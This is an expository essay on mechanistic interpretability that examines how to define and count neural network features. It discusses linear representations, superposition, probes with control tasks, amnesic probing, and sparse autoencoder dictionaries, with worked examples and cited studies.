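# Identifying neural network features by their downstream effects when activations vary

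## What a feature is and what it takes to identify one

A feature is a unit into which researchers divide a neural network's internal activity in order to explain how the network works. A typical feature becomes active when a text is in French, or when an image contains a dog's head. Many explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies these internals, describe how features act on other features. Researchers disagree, though, about what makes something one feature rather than two, and about when two episodes of activity are cases of the same feature. One proposal is that two episodes belong to the same feature if they have the same effect on what the network does next.

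### Layers, activations and interventions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights set by training, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one, the ReLU, turns every negative number into zero. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer produces one list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each token position. This vector is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed line along which a vector can have a larger or smaller component.

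Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a transformer as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. Layer ℓ updates the stream by addition:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the activation vector. The attention term mostly moves information between token positions. The MLP term transforms the information at one position, starting from h′, the stream after attention has written to it. Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so what an early layer wrote can still matter many layers later. At the end, the model compares the last vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. With only two possible tokens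 and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities would be about 88% and 12%.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during a run. For example, the activation vector (2.6, 0.8) has a component of 2.6 along the direction (1, 0). Ablation removes that component, which leaves (0, 0.8). Patching replaces it with the component from a run on another input, say 0.5, which gives (0.5, 0.8). Steering adds an amount the researcher chooses, say 3, which gives (5.6, 0.8). The rest of the run then continues as usual, and the researcher records the downstream effect, which is the change in later layers or in the output. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often infer what a component does this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case of steering,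 in which researchers raised the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the model's text turned towards the bridge.

### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form most researchers now use. In this form, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where φᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ is its strength on the present input. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8). A text about a rather happy cat, with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1, produces (2, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The component of this activation along (1, 0) is 2.6, which is more than the strength of "cat" because "happy"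 adds 0.6 in that direction. Taking the dot product with (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to "happy", removes this contribution and gives the correct strength, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses the same pair of words to distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the direction used to read it out.

Lee and colleagues separate a strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. The evidence also depends on which features the researcher looks for. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes (small models trained to predict a property from activation vectors)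 reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) go further and argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ over when two representations count as the same. Their example is a study of the direction behind a model's refusals. The study added a vector to activations, which depends on the vector's length, and also removed the activations' component along it, which depends only on the line the vector spans. It reported both results as evidence for one refusal direction. Both operations are legitimate, but saying that they concern the same feature assumes a view about what counts as the same.

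### More features than dimensions

A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition. If we add a third feature to the example, "rain", with the direction (0, 1), the activation (0.6, 0.8) has two possible readings: "happy" at strength 1, or "cat" at 0.6 together with "rain" at 0.8. The vector alone isn't enough to tell which is correct. Superposition can still be useful if features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because the reading with fewer features is then usually the right one.

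Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. A later nonlinear step has to filter out this spillover, called interference.

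Because overlap alone proves little, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also require that a single decoder of a stated kind can recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. Their simplest case is two features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. So even the number of features that one dimension holds depends on which decoders the researcher allows. In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons (individual entries of the vector, in layers where a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately) often respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen even when features do not outnumber neurons.

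### Three uses of the word

All of this assumes that "cat", "happy" and "rain" are the features. Researchers use the word "feature" in at least three ways, and each gives a different reason for calling these the features.

In the most ambitious sense of the term, features are the primitives of the algorithm that the network carries out. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network to a compiled computer program: the weights are the binary code, the activations are the memory, and the researcher has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables. But there may be no single clean algorithm to recover, and even when there is, it can be hard to find. Researchers have explained one small network, trained to add numbers on a clock face, in three successive ways. They first checked by brute force that one of its layers in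 effect multiplied sines and cosines. One of them then conjectured that the layer did this by approximating (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and subtracting, which yields xy. Later work found that it was approximating a trigonometric integral. The best-supported cases of features as true primitives all come from toy networks of about this size.

In everyday practice, researchers use "feature" more loosely to mean a noticeable property of the input that the network represents and that they can manipulate with sensible results. Barez and colleagues define it similarly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. They add that finding one such structure for refusal does not show that it is the only one. A direction can meet this definition without being a step in any algorithm.

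Much theoretical work takes the features as given. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the experimenters generate the feature values and feed them in. This is a fair way to study how a network stores features, but it doesn't help identify the features of a trained language model, where they aren't known in advance.

Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a feature they are confident in. Defining a feature as any function of the input would be too broad, since "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". Restricting features to properties that humans understand would exclude those that a network has learned but we don't understand. They settle for properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and concede that this definition is slightly circular.

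### Two, four or twenty features

The difficulty appears even in a toy network that classifies each image as a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. Researchers examine it on twenty images. At one layer, the first number in the activation vector is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A red cube gives (1, 1) and a blue egg gives (−1, −1). The next layer has a pair of numbers for each of the four answers, and it scores an answer by taking the dot product of that pair with the activation.

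The obvious description has two features, redness and cubeness. An equally correct description has four, one for each kind of object, with directions that point to the four corners of a square. A third lists what the network does with each of the twenty images, which makes twenty features. All three descriptions correctly predict all twenty answers.

Interventions only partly distinguish the first two descriptions. For a red cube, the network scores "red cube" at 2, "red egg" and "blue cube" at 0, and "blue egg" at −2. Ablating redness leaves (0, 1), so both cubes score 1 and both eggs score −1. Ablating the "red cube" direction leaves (0, 0), so all four scores become 0. The effects differ, but both interventions are available in the same network, and a researcher can't tell from either result which one removed a real unit.

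The choice would be harder in a more realistic network. Such a network might also use small cues, such as a furry surface or a slight translucency, and these could move the four kinds of object out of a common plane. A description with two features would then lose information that a description with four keeps. The longer lists are also useful for testing, because if the network treats all objects of one kind alike, such as all red cubes, a tester can check four cases instead of every image. But an explanation built on the wrong units may wrongly predict what the network does on new inputs.

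### What a criterion of identity has to settle

The missing rule is what philosophers call a criterion of identity, which states when something is the same as, or different from, a given thing of its kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* traces the phrase to Gottlob Frege, who observed in 1884 that nobody can count things without knowing what kind of thing to count. The same object can be counted as one deck or fifty-two cards. For features, a criterion has to settle how many are present in one activation, whether two inputs share a feature, and how many features there are in all. The three descriptions of the toy network differ on all of these points.

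| Description | Features active for one image of a red cube | Shared with a red egg? | Shared with another red cube? | Features in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | 2 | Yes, redness | Yes, both | 2 |
| Kinds of object | 1 | No | Yes | 4 |
| Single images | 1 | No | No | 20 |

Being able to tell whether two things are the same doesn't always let us count them. David Wiggins, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, pointed out that the Pope's crown is made of crowns. We can tell whether this crown is the one we saw yesterday, but there is no definite answer to how many crowns are on the Pope's head. Similarly, we might have a rule for reliably identifying when two activations have a feature in common that doesn't determine how many features there are.

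Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They note that biologists explain the same organism by its organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and they suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention. Olah's intuition, by contrast, is that a car detector seems importantly different from a "car and cat" detector, which looks like an arbitrary mixture. The pluralist view is easier to defend on present evidence, but it does not solve the problem, because someone who has chosen to describe the toy network by kinds of object still needs a rule for deciding whether a new image, of a purple and slightly rounded cube, belongs to one of the four kinds.

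### Vehicle and content

"Feature" is also ambiguous. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which the same researchers use the word sometimes for something inside the network, with weights connecting it to other features, and sometimes for something in the picture, such as a dog's head. Older philosophy of mind can clear this up by calling the internal state that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content.

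Vehicles and contents do not correspond one to one. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is a single vehicle with at least two contents, while refusal may be one content with several vehicles in different layers. A criterion of identity for contents would therefore give a different count from one for vehicles. Downstream effects bear most directly on vehicles, because an intervention changes an internal state rather than the thing that state represents.

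It is also an open question what kind of thing the vehicle is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects that researchers call features: individual neurons, directions, parts of a circuit, and entries in the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a model trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few dictionary items at a time). Vehicles may be more abstract than any of these. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some contents, such as "the two shapes are the same", may have no separate part of a circuit that corresponds to them, only an operation that puts the circuit into the right state.

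### Four ways activations vary

Activations vary in at least four ways that make it harder to identify a feature by its effects. It would be easy if a feature were always fully on or fully off, and always did the same thing when on.

A feature's downstream effects vary with its strength and with context. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes max(0, x + y − 1), where x is the strength of the feature under study and y is the strength of another feature. When y is 0, raising x from 0 to 1 doesn't change the neuron's output, but raising it from 1 to 2 increases the output by 1. The effect of changing x therefore depends on its starting value. It also depends on the other feature, because when y is 1, raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1.

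Activations also vary along continuous ranges. Language models arrange the months in a circle, and Lee and colleagues list work that found numbers on a spiral. A circle of months could be one feature, twelve, or the two coordinates of a plane. The shape alone does not show which, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that such circles can arise when a network compresses features that each have their own single direction.

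Finally, activations vary between networks and between training runs. Elhage and colleagues describe how to apply an invertible linear transformation to a model's word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, which gives an identical model with different coordinates. Having the same coordinates therefore cannot be what makes features in different networks the same.

The tools for finding features add variation even when the network stays fixed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts two dictionary items from separately trained sparse autoencoders as a match if their directions are within about 46 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.7). *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), using its own matching procedure, found matches in a second run for 91.8% of directions in a dictionary of 512 items, but for only 54.5% in one of 32,768. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across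 Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares features by their effects instead of their directions, testing whether ablating a feature has the same effect from one run to the next.

Using downstream effects as a criterion of identity for features would require a rule for deciding when a weak and a strong activation are cases of the same feature, and when a difference in effect comes from the surroundings rather than the feature itself. The rule would also have to determine where, if anywhere, a continuous range divides, and what it takes for two networks to share a feature. It could not rely on an inventory, a finite list of features fixed in advance, because whoever draws up the list has already decided what counts as one feature.

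## Probes: a feature as what can be read off an activation

The simplest proposal is that a network has whatever features a researcher can read off its activations. Researchers do this by training probes. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result p estimates the probability that the input has the property. For a continuous quantity, such as how many brackets are open at a given point in a text, the probe omits σ and predicts the value as ŷ = w·h + b. In both cases the researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activations, fits w and b to the labels without changing the network, and tests the probe on new inputs.

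In the last section, we recovered a strength of 2 for "cat" by taking the dot product of the activation with (1, −0.75). This was a linear probe with b = 0. If we set b = −1 and apply σ, the same weights make a yes-or-no probe, which gives σ(2 − 1), or a 73% probability that the text is about a cat.

On this view, "the network has feature F" means that a probe of an agreed kind, trained on activations at some layer, predicts F on new inputs with an error below an agreed threshold. Two activations are cases of the same feature if the probe predicts F from both. *Probing Classifiers*, a 2021 survey, notes that a probe's performance depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network. Whether a network has a feature, in this sense, therefore also depends on the choice of probe and dataset.

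### The researcher brings the list

A probe needs labels, so the researcher has to choose the property before training starts. Probing therefore tests only for properties the researcher has already thought of. A researcher who had probed the Othello network only for black and white pieces would have badly underestimated what it represents.

Probing doesn't narrow the list down much either. In the toy network that classifies red and blue eggs and cubes, a linear probe can find redness, cubeness and each of the four kinds of object without error. For "red cube", it can add the two numbers in the activation and subtract 1, which gives 1 for a red cube and a negative number for everything else. Probing rules out the description with twenty features, because all red cubes produce the same activation at that layer and no probe could tell them apart. But it gives no basis for choosing between the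 descriptions with two and four features. The results also depend on the kind of probe, since a probe with a hidden layer can pick out "red cube or blue egg" but no linear probe can.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes a related problem, called the disjunction problem, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a horse in poor light produces the same internal state as a dog. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse. But a probe for "dog" would make some errors, while a probe for "dog, or horse in poor light" would make none. Decoding alone therefore favors the disjunctive feature.

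### Control tasks

High accuracy can also come from the probe rather than the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in the language model ELMo, using probes that assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

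A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's success on real tags means much less, because it learned random tags almost as well. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units lowered its score on random tags to 80.6%, but it still scored 97.2% on real ones. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better tagging than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity, the gap between the scores on real and random tags (31.4 points against 26.0), so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

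Control tasks don't reveal when a probe has found something merely correlated with its labels. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones from the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes did well at first, but their accuracy collapsed on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. They had found something that correlated with truth in the original statements rather than truth itself.

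### Decoding without use

Even when a probe has found the right property, it shows only that the activations contain the information, which later layers may not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, by removing the information and measuring how the model's predictions changed. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a check, they also removed the same number of random directions.

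BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
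| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly matter to BERT's predictions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because randomly removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activation vectors did almost as much damage as deleting those relations. Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, compared with a baseline of about 59% for guessing the most common label, but deleting them did no harm when BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than random deletion did. So whether a network uses a piece of information can depend on the task it is performing.

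The number of directions makes it hard to use probing as a criterion of feature identity. Each round removed one direction per label, and phrase starts have two labels, yes and no, so their 36 directions came from eighteen rounds. For most of those rounds, a new probe could still find phrase starts in what the earlier rounds had left. Probe accuracy can't settle whether these are one feature or eighteen because, in the terms of the last section, a probe identifies a content but not how many vehicles carry it.

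Recent experiments show the same gap between decoding and use, and some also show how hard the gap is to interpret. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The depth, or number of brackets still open, runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this string. In harder versions of the task, a depth probe's output had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth, but ablating the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy depended instead on the attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Blocking that link cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4 points.

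These networks do appear to use the depth they compute. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that attention compares to select positions, they found that the decoded directions contributed to choosing the link. An ablation that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use a feature. Yetman illustrates this with a house that burns down after a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Preventing either one alone would not have saved the house, though both were causes.

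An activation can also affect the output when a linear probe reads the relevant feature poorly from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer trained to count objects, which gives its answer from a special summary token. In the middle layers, linear probes recovered the total count poorly from the tokens for individual objects. Yet patching one such token from an image with two objects into a run on an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes on the object tokens were over 90% accurate, but patching those tokens had no effect, presumably because the summary token already contained the necessary information. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) states the common view that decodability is necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. The counting results give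 reason for caution about the claim that it is necessary, at least when the probes are linear.

Results from larger language models are more mixed. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares how well a linear method decodes a concept's parent in a hierarchy with how well the directions it finds control the model's words. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both, but Qwen3 14B often had reasonable decoding and weak control. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) finds that, across 32 models, the accuracy of syntax probes does not predict how well a model handles pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar.

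Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, whose direction was already known to affect the model's behaviour. The model judged factual statements under instructions to deceive. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into latents, the items of its dictionary. They ranked the latents by how closely they align with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly small changes to them affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating latents that ranked high on both flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random sets.

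Part of this gap arises because choosing latents by their alignment with the probe's weights ignores how active they are, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose sixteen latents by their actual contribution to the probe's output, ablating them flipped 17.6% of answers. The gap was also smaller when they ranked latents on half of the statements and tested on the rest (12.2% against 8.5%). This suggests that a probe direction can have causal effects even though its weights are a poor guide to which of its parts produce them.

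### What it takes to represent something

Philosophers have tried to say what has to be added to decoding. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
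- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A probe can establish the information condition. The mutual information between a property Z and the activations is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. For example, if half of all inputs have the property, H(Z) is one bit. If a probe then has an expected loss of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the property. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because the loss gives only a lower bound on the mutual information.

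To test whether a model uses a property, Harding requires an intervention that makes the property harder for every plausible probe to read, leaves other properties alone, and worsens the output in the expected way. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the intervention removes information about singular and plural, the two should move towards 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" would not count, because it changes tense rather than number. The experiment on Gemma does reasonably well by this standard. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "True" to "False", as one would expect from removing evidence of truth.

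Showing that a model misrepresents something also requires an intervention, since a wrong reading from a probe might be the probe's own error. Harding imagines that BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, while holding everything else fixed, should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

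Yetman replaces these conditions with four that are jointly sufficient. An internal state must carry information about something, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman drops the misrepresentation condition, which Harding motivates by the need to explain failures. A map that shows only the highways correctly can still guide a driver who stays on them, so inaccuracy does not always lead to failure. Yetman also objects that Harding's conditions are relative to a single task, whereas a map of Toronto should help to explain journeys all over the city.

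| Condition | Whose | Can a successful probe establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Harding and Yetman | Yes |
| Exploitability | Yetman | Disputed |
| Use | Harding | No, it takes an ablation |
| Robust behaviour and causal role | Yetman | No, they take an intervention |
| Possible misrepresentation | Harding | No, it takes a correction that improves the output |

The disputed case depends on what "can exploit" means. Yetman argues that if a small linear probe can read the information, a much larger network can too. This shows that a network could learn to read the information, but the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights. If those weights are zero along the relevant direction, a probe will succeed even though nothing in the network can respond to the information. Elsewhere in the paper, Yetman says that exploitability will probably have to be tested by intervention,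 which seems the safer position.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe this as the difference between usable information and information that is actually used. Usability depends on format. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but not in a form that a linear decoder can read. Later visual processing can't add information about the object, but it can make the information easier to read. Linear probes measure usability, assuming that the rest of the system reads linearly. To find out whether the information is used, Baker and colleagues look to interventions, such as those on a motion-sensitive area of monkeys' brains that change the animals' judgments of which way a field of dots is moving.

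### Graded quantities and probes with interventions

When activations vary in strength, probing has an advantage over criteria that sort them into "on" and "off", because it needs no cut-off below which weak activity stops counting. A linear probe for bracket depth, for example, uses one direction for every depth, so depths of 1 and 7 are different values of the same feature. The scale may not carry over to new conditions, though. On strings longer or deeper than those in training, the probes of Sharma and colleagues still tended to order depths correctly but predicted the numbers badly. Quantities that a network represents along a curve also need more than one direction.

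Researchers can make up for much of what probes lack by adding an intervention. Barez and colleagues do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, but they note that recent studies use interventions to check the directions that probes find. The Othello network is the standard example. As Yetman recounts, Nanda and colleagues followed up their probes by adding a vector to the network's activations to flip one square from "yours" to "mine". The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses its record of the board, and much better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone.

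The best direction for reading a feature may be a bad one for changing it. In the cat example, the probe's weights were (1, −0.75). Adding that vector to an activation raises "cat" by about 1.56 but also lowers "happy" by about 0.94, because the probe subtracts the contribution of "happy". If the network's output then changes, either feature could be responsible. Ablation has a similar problem. Deleting a property completely can take hundreds of directions, as it did in BERT, and this also removes other information. If only a few directions are deleted, enough of the property may remain for the network to behave as before. Harding's remedy is to train probes for the other properties too and check that their readings hardly change, but this only protects properties that someone has listed.

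## Sparse dictionaries: a feature as an item in a learned list

A probe can only detect a property that somebody has already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. One could therefore treat the items in this dictionary as the network's features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this on a one-layer language model. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so single neurons were poor units of analysis. They trained SAEs on the activations of the layer's 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 items.

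### What makes something a latent

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from the active latents:

f(h) = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here ĥ is the rebuilt version of the activation vector h, and W, b and c are learned weights and constants. Each latent i has a strength fᵢ, which can't be negative, and a direction dᵢ of length 1. The encoder works like a large bank of linear probes, one per latent, for which nobody supplied labels. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

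‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes activity, with a weight λ that the researcher sets, and this pushes most strengths to zero. If directions weren't required to have length 1, the SAE could avoid the penalty by making every direction longer and every strength smaller.

The activation (2.6, 0.8) from the earlier example shows how the two terms work. With "cat" at (1, 0), "happy" at (0.6, 0.8) and "rain" at (0, 1), two combinations rebuild it exactly: "cat" at 2 with "happy" at 1, or "cat" at 2.6 with "rain" at 0.8. The total strengths are 3 and 3.4, so the loss is lower for "cat" with "happy". A single latent pointing straight at this activation could rebuild it at a strength of only 2.72, so a separate item for "cat and happy in a ratio of two to one" would lower the loss further if the dictionary had room. In a small dictionary,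 such an item is worth including only if the combination is common.

Many newer SAEs use other methods to limit how many latents are active. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, without penalizing latents for their strength. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

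All of these dictionaries give a simple criterion of identity: two activations share a feature if the same latent is active in both, whether weakly or strongly. Such a criterion should also determine how many features there are and how many are active at once. But the researcher sets the first number by choosing the dictionary's size and, in a TopK SAE, sets the second as well.

The loss does not take into account what later layers do. A direction along which activations vary a lot will get latents even if it has no effect on later layers, while a direction with little variation and a large effect may get none. Bricken and colleagues note that because downstream effects play no part in training, they can serve as an independent check on the result. (Some later methods do train dictionaries on effects.) They also deliberately chose a fairly weak algorithm, an SAE whose encoder is about as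 powerful as one of the network's own layers, because a stronger one might extract features that the network itself cannot read.

### When only one list will do

If many different lists rebuilt the activations equally well, it would be hard to call any of them the network's own. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that under certain assumptions there is only one efficient list.

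They assume that every activation is exactly h = Az. The columns of A are M directions, called atoms, and z gives their strengths, at most K of which are positive while the rest are zero. Two different sets of strengths must never produce the same activation, or nearly the same. Formally, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, since the difference between two sets of strengths can have that many. "Cat", "happy" and "rain" meet this condition if only one of them is ever present, but not if two can be present together, which is why (0.6, 0.8) had two readings. Every set of K atoms must also occur together in the inputs, at strengths varied enough that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all.

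Given these assumptions, no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active items. A dictionary with fewer than M items needs at least 2K active items for some inputs. Any exact dictionary with M items, of which at most K are active at once, is the same list in a different order. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person needs to describe a tree on its own. That takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better words.

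The theorem is correct, and its proof has a computer-checked version, but it relies on strong assumptions. Real SAEs never rebuild activations exactly. A word can't begin with both "a" and "b", so features for first letters violate the richness condition. The theorem also doesn't rule out longer lists, since adding a useless item to the true list makes it no less accurate or sparse.

A companion result, which they call the recovery principle, is closer to practice. It concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom and that fit a particular collection of data only approximately. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of m items then recovers, to any chosen accuracy, every atom with

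pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The dictionary must allow K active items, and its loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible. No atom may always accompany another, and strengths must be well spread out. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms they already have and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, though. If the atom in position r of the ranking is active in proportion to 1/r², a dictionary 100 times larger has only about ten times as many guaranteed atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than the theorem promises.

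Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents in one model and 69.4% in the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries, where a match meant that the two latents' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they compared latents by the inputs that activated them instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

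Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also trained dictionaries on different datasets, including some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between 26% and 59% of latents had matches across datasets, compared with at most 15%, and typically about 1%, of principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation in the data. This is good evidence that SAEs don't divide activations up arbitrarily, but weaker evidence that they find what a network computes with, because an embedding comes at the end of a model's computation and no later layers use it. Peng et al. suggest testing the theory inside a language model next.

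### Splitting and absorption

The claim that dictionaries keep their common items is surprising, because researchers had repeatedly seen items disappear as dictionaries grew. Dorrell (2026) gives the standard examples in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64, and none for base64 in general. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a latent for that specific word activates instead.

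Dorrell shows that the training objective produces both effects by itself, so they aren't evidence that networks lack general categories. Suppose a network represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "labrador" as (0, 1), so that a labrador gives (1, 1). Representing a labrador takes a total strength of 2 with separate latents for these two directions, but only 1.41 with one latent pointing at (1, 1). The dictionary that minimizes total strength therefore has one latent for labradors, which includes their being dogs, and another for all other dogs. Dorrell's general result is that, under a loss that penalizes strength, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when some other latent is. So the dictionary would lack a general "dog" latent even if the network had a "dog" feature.

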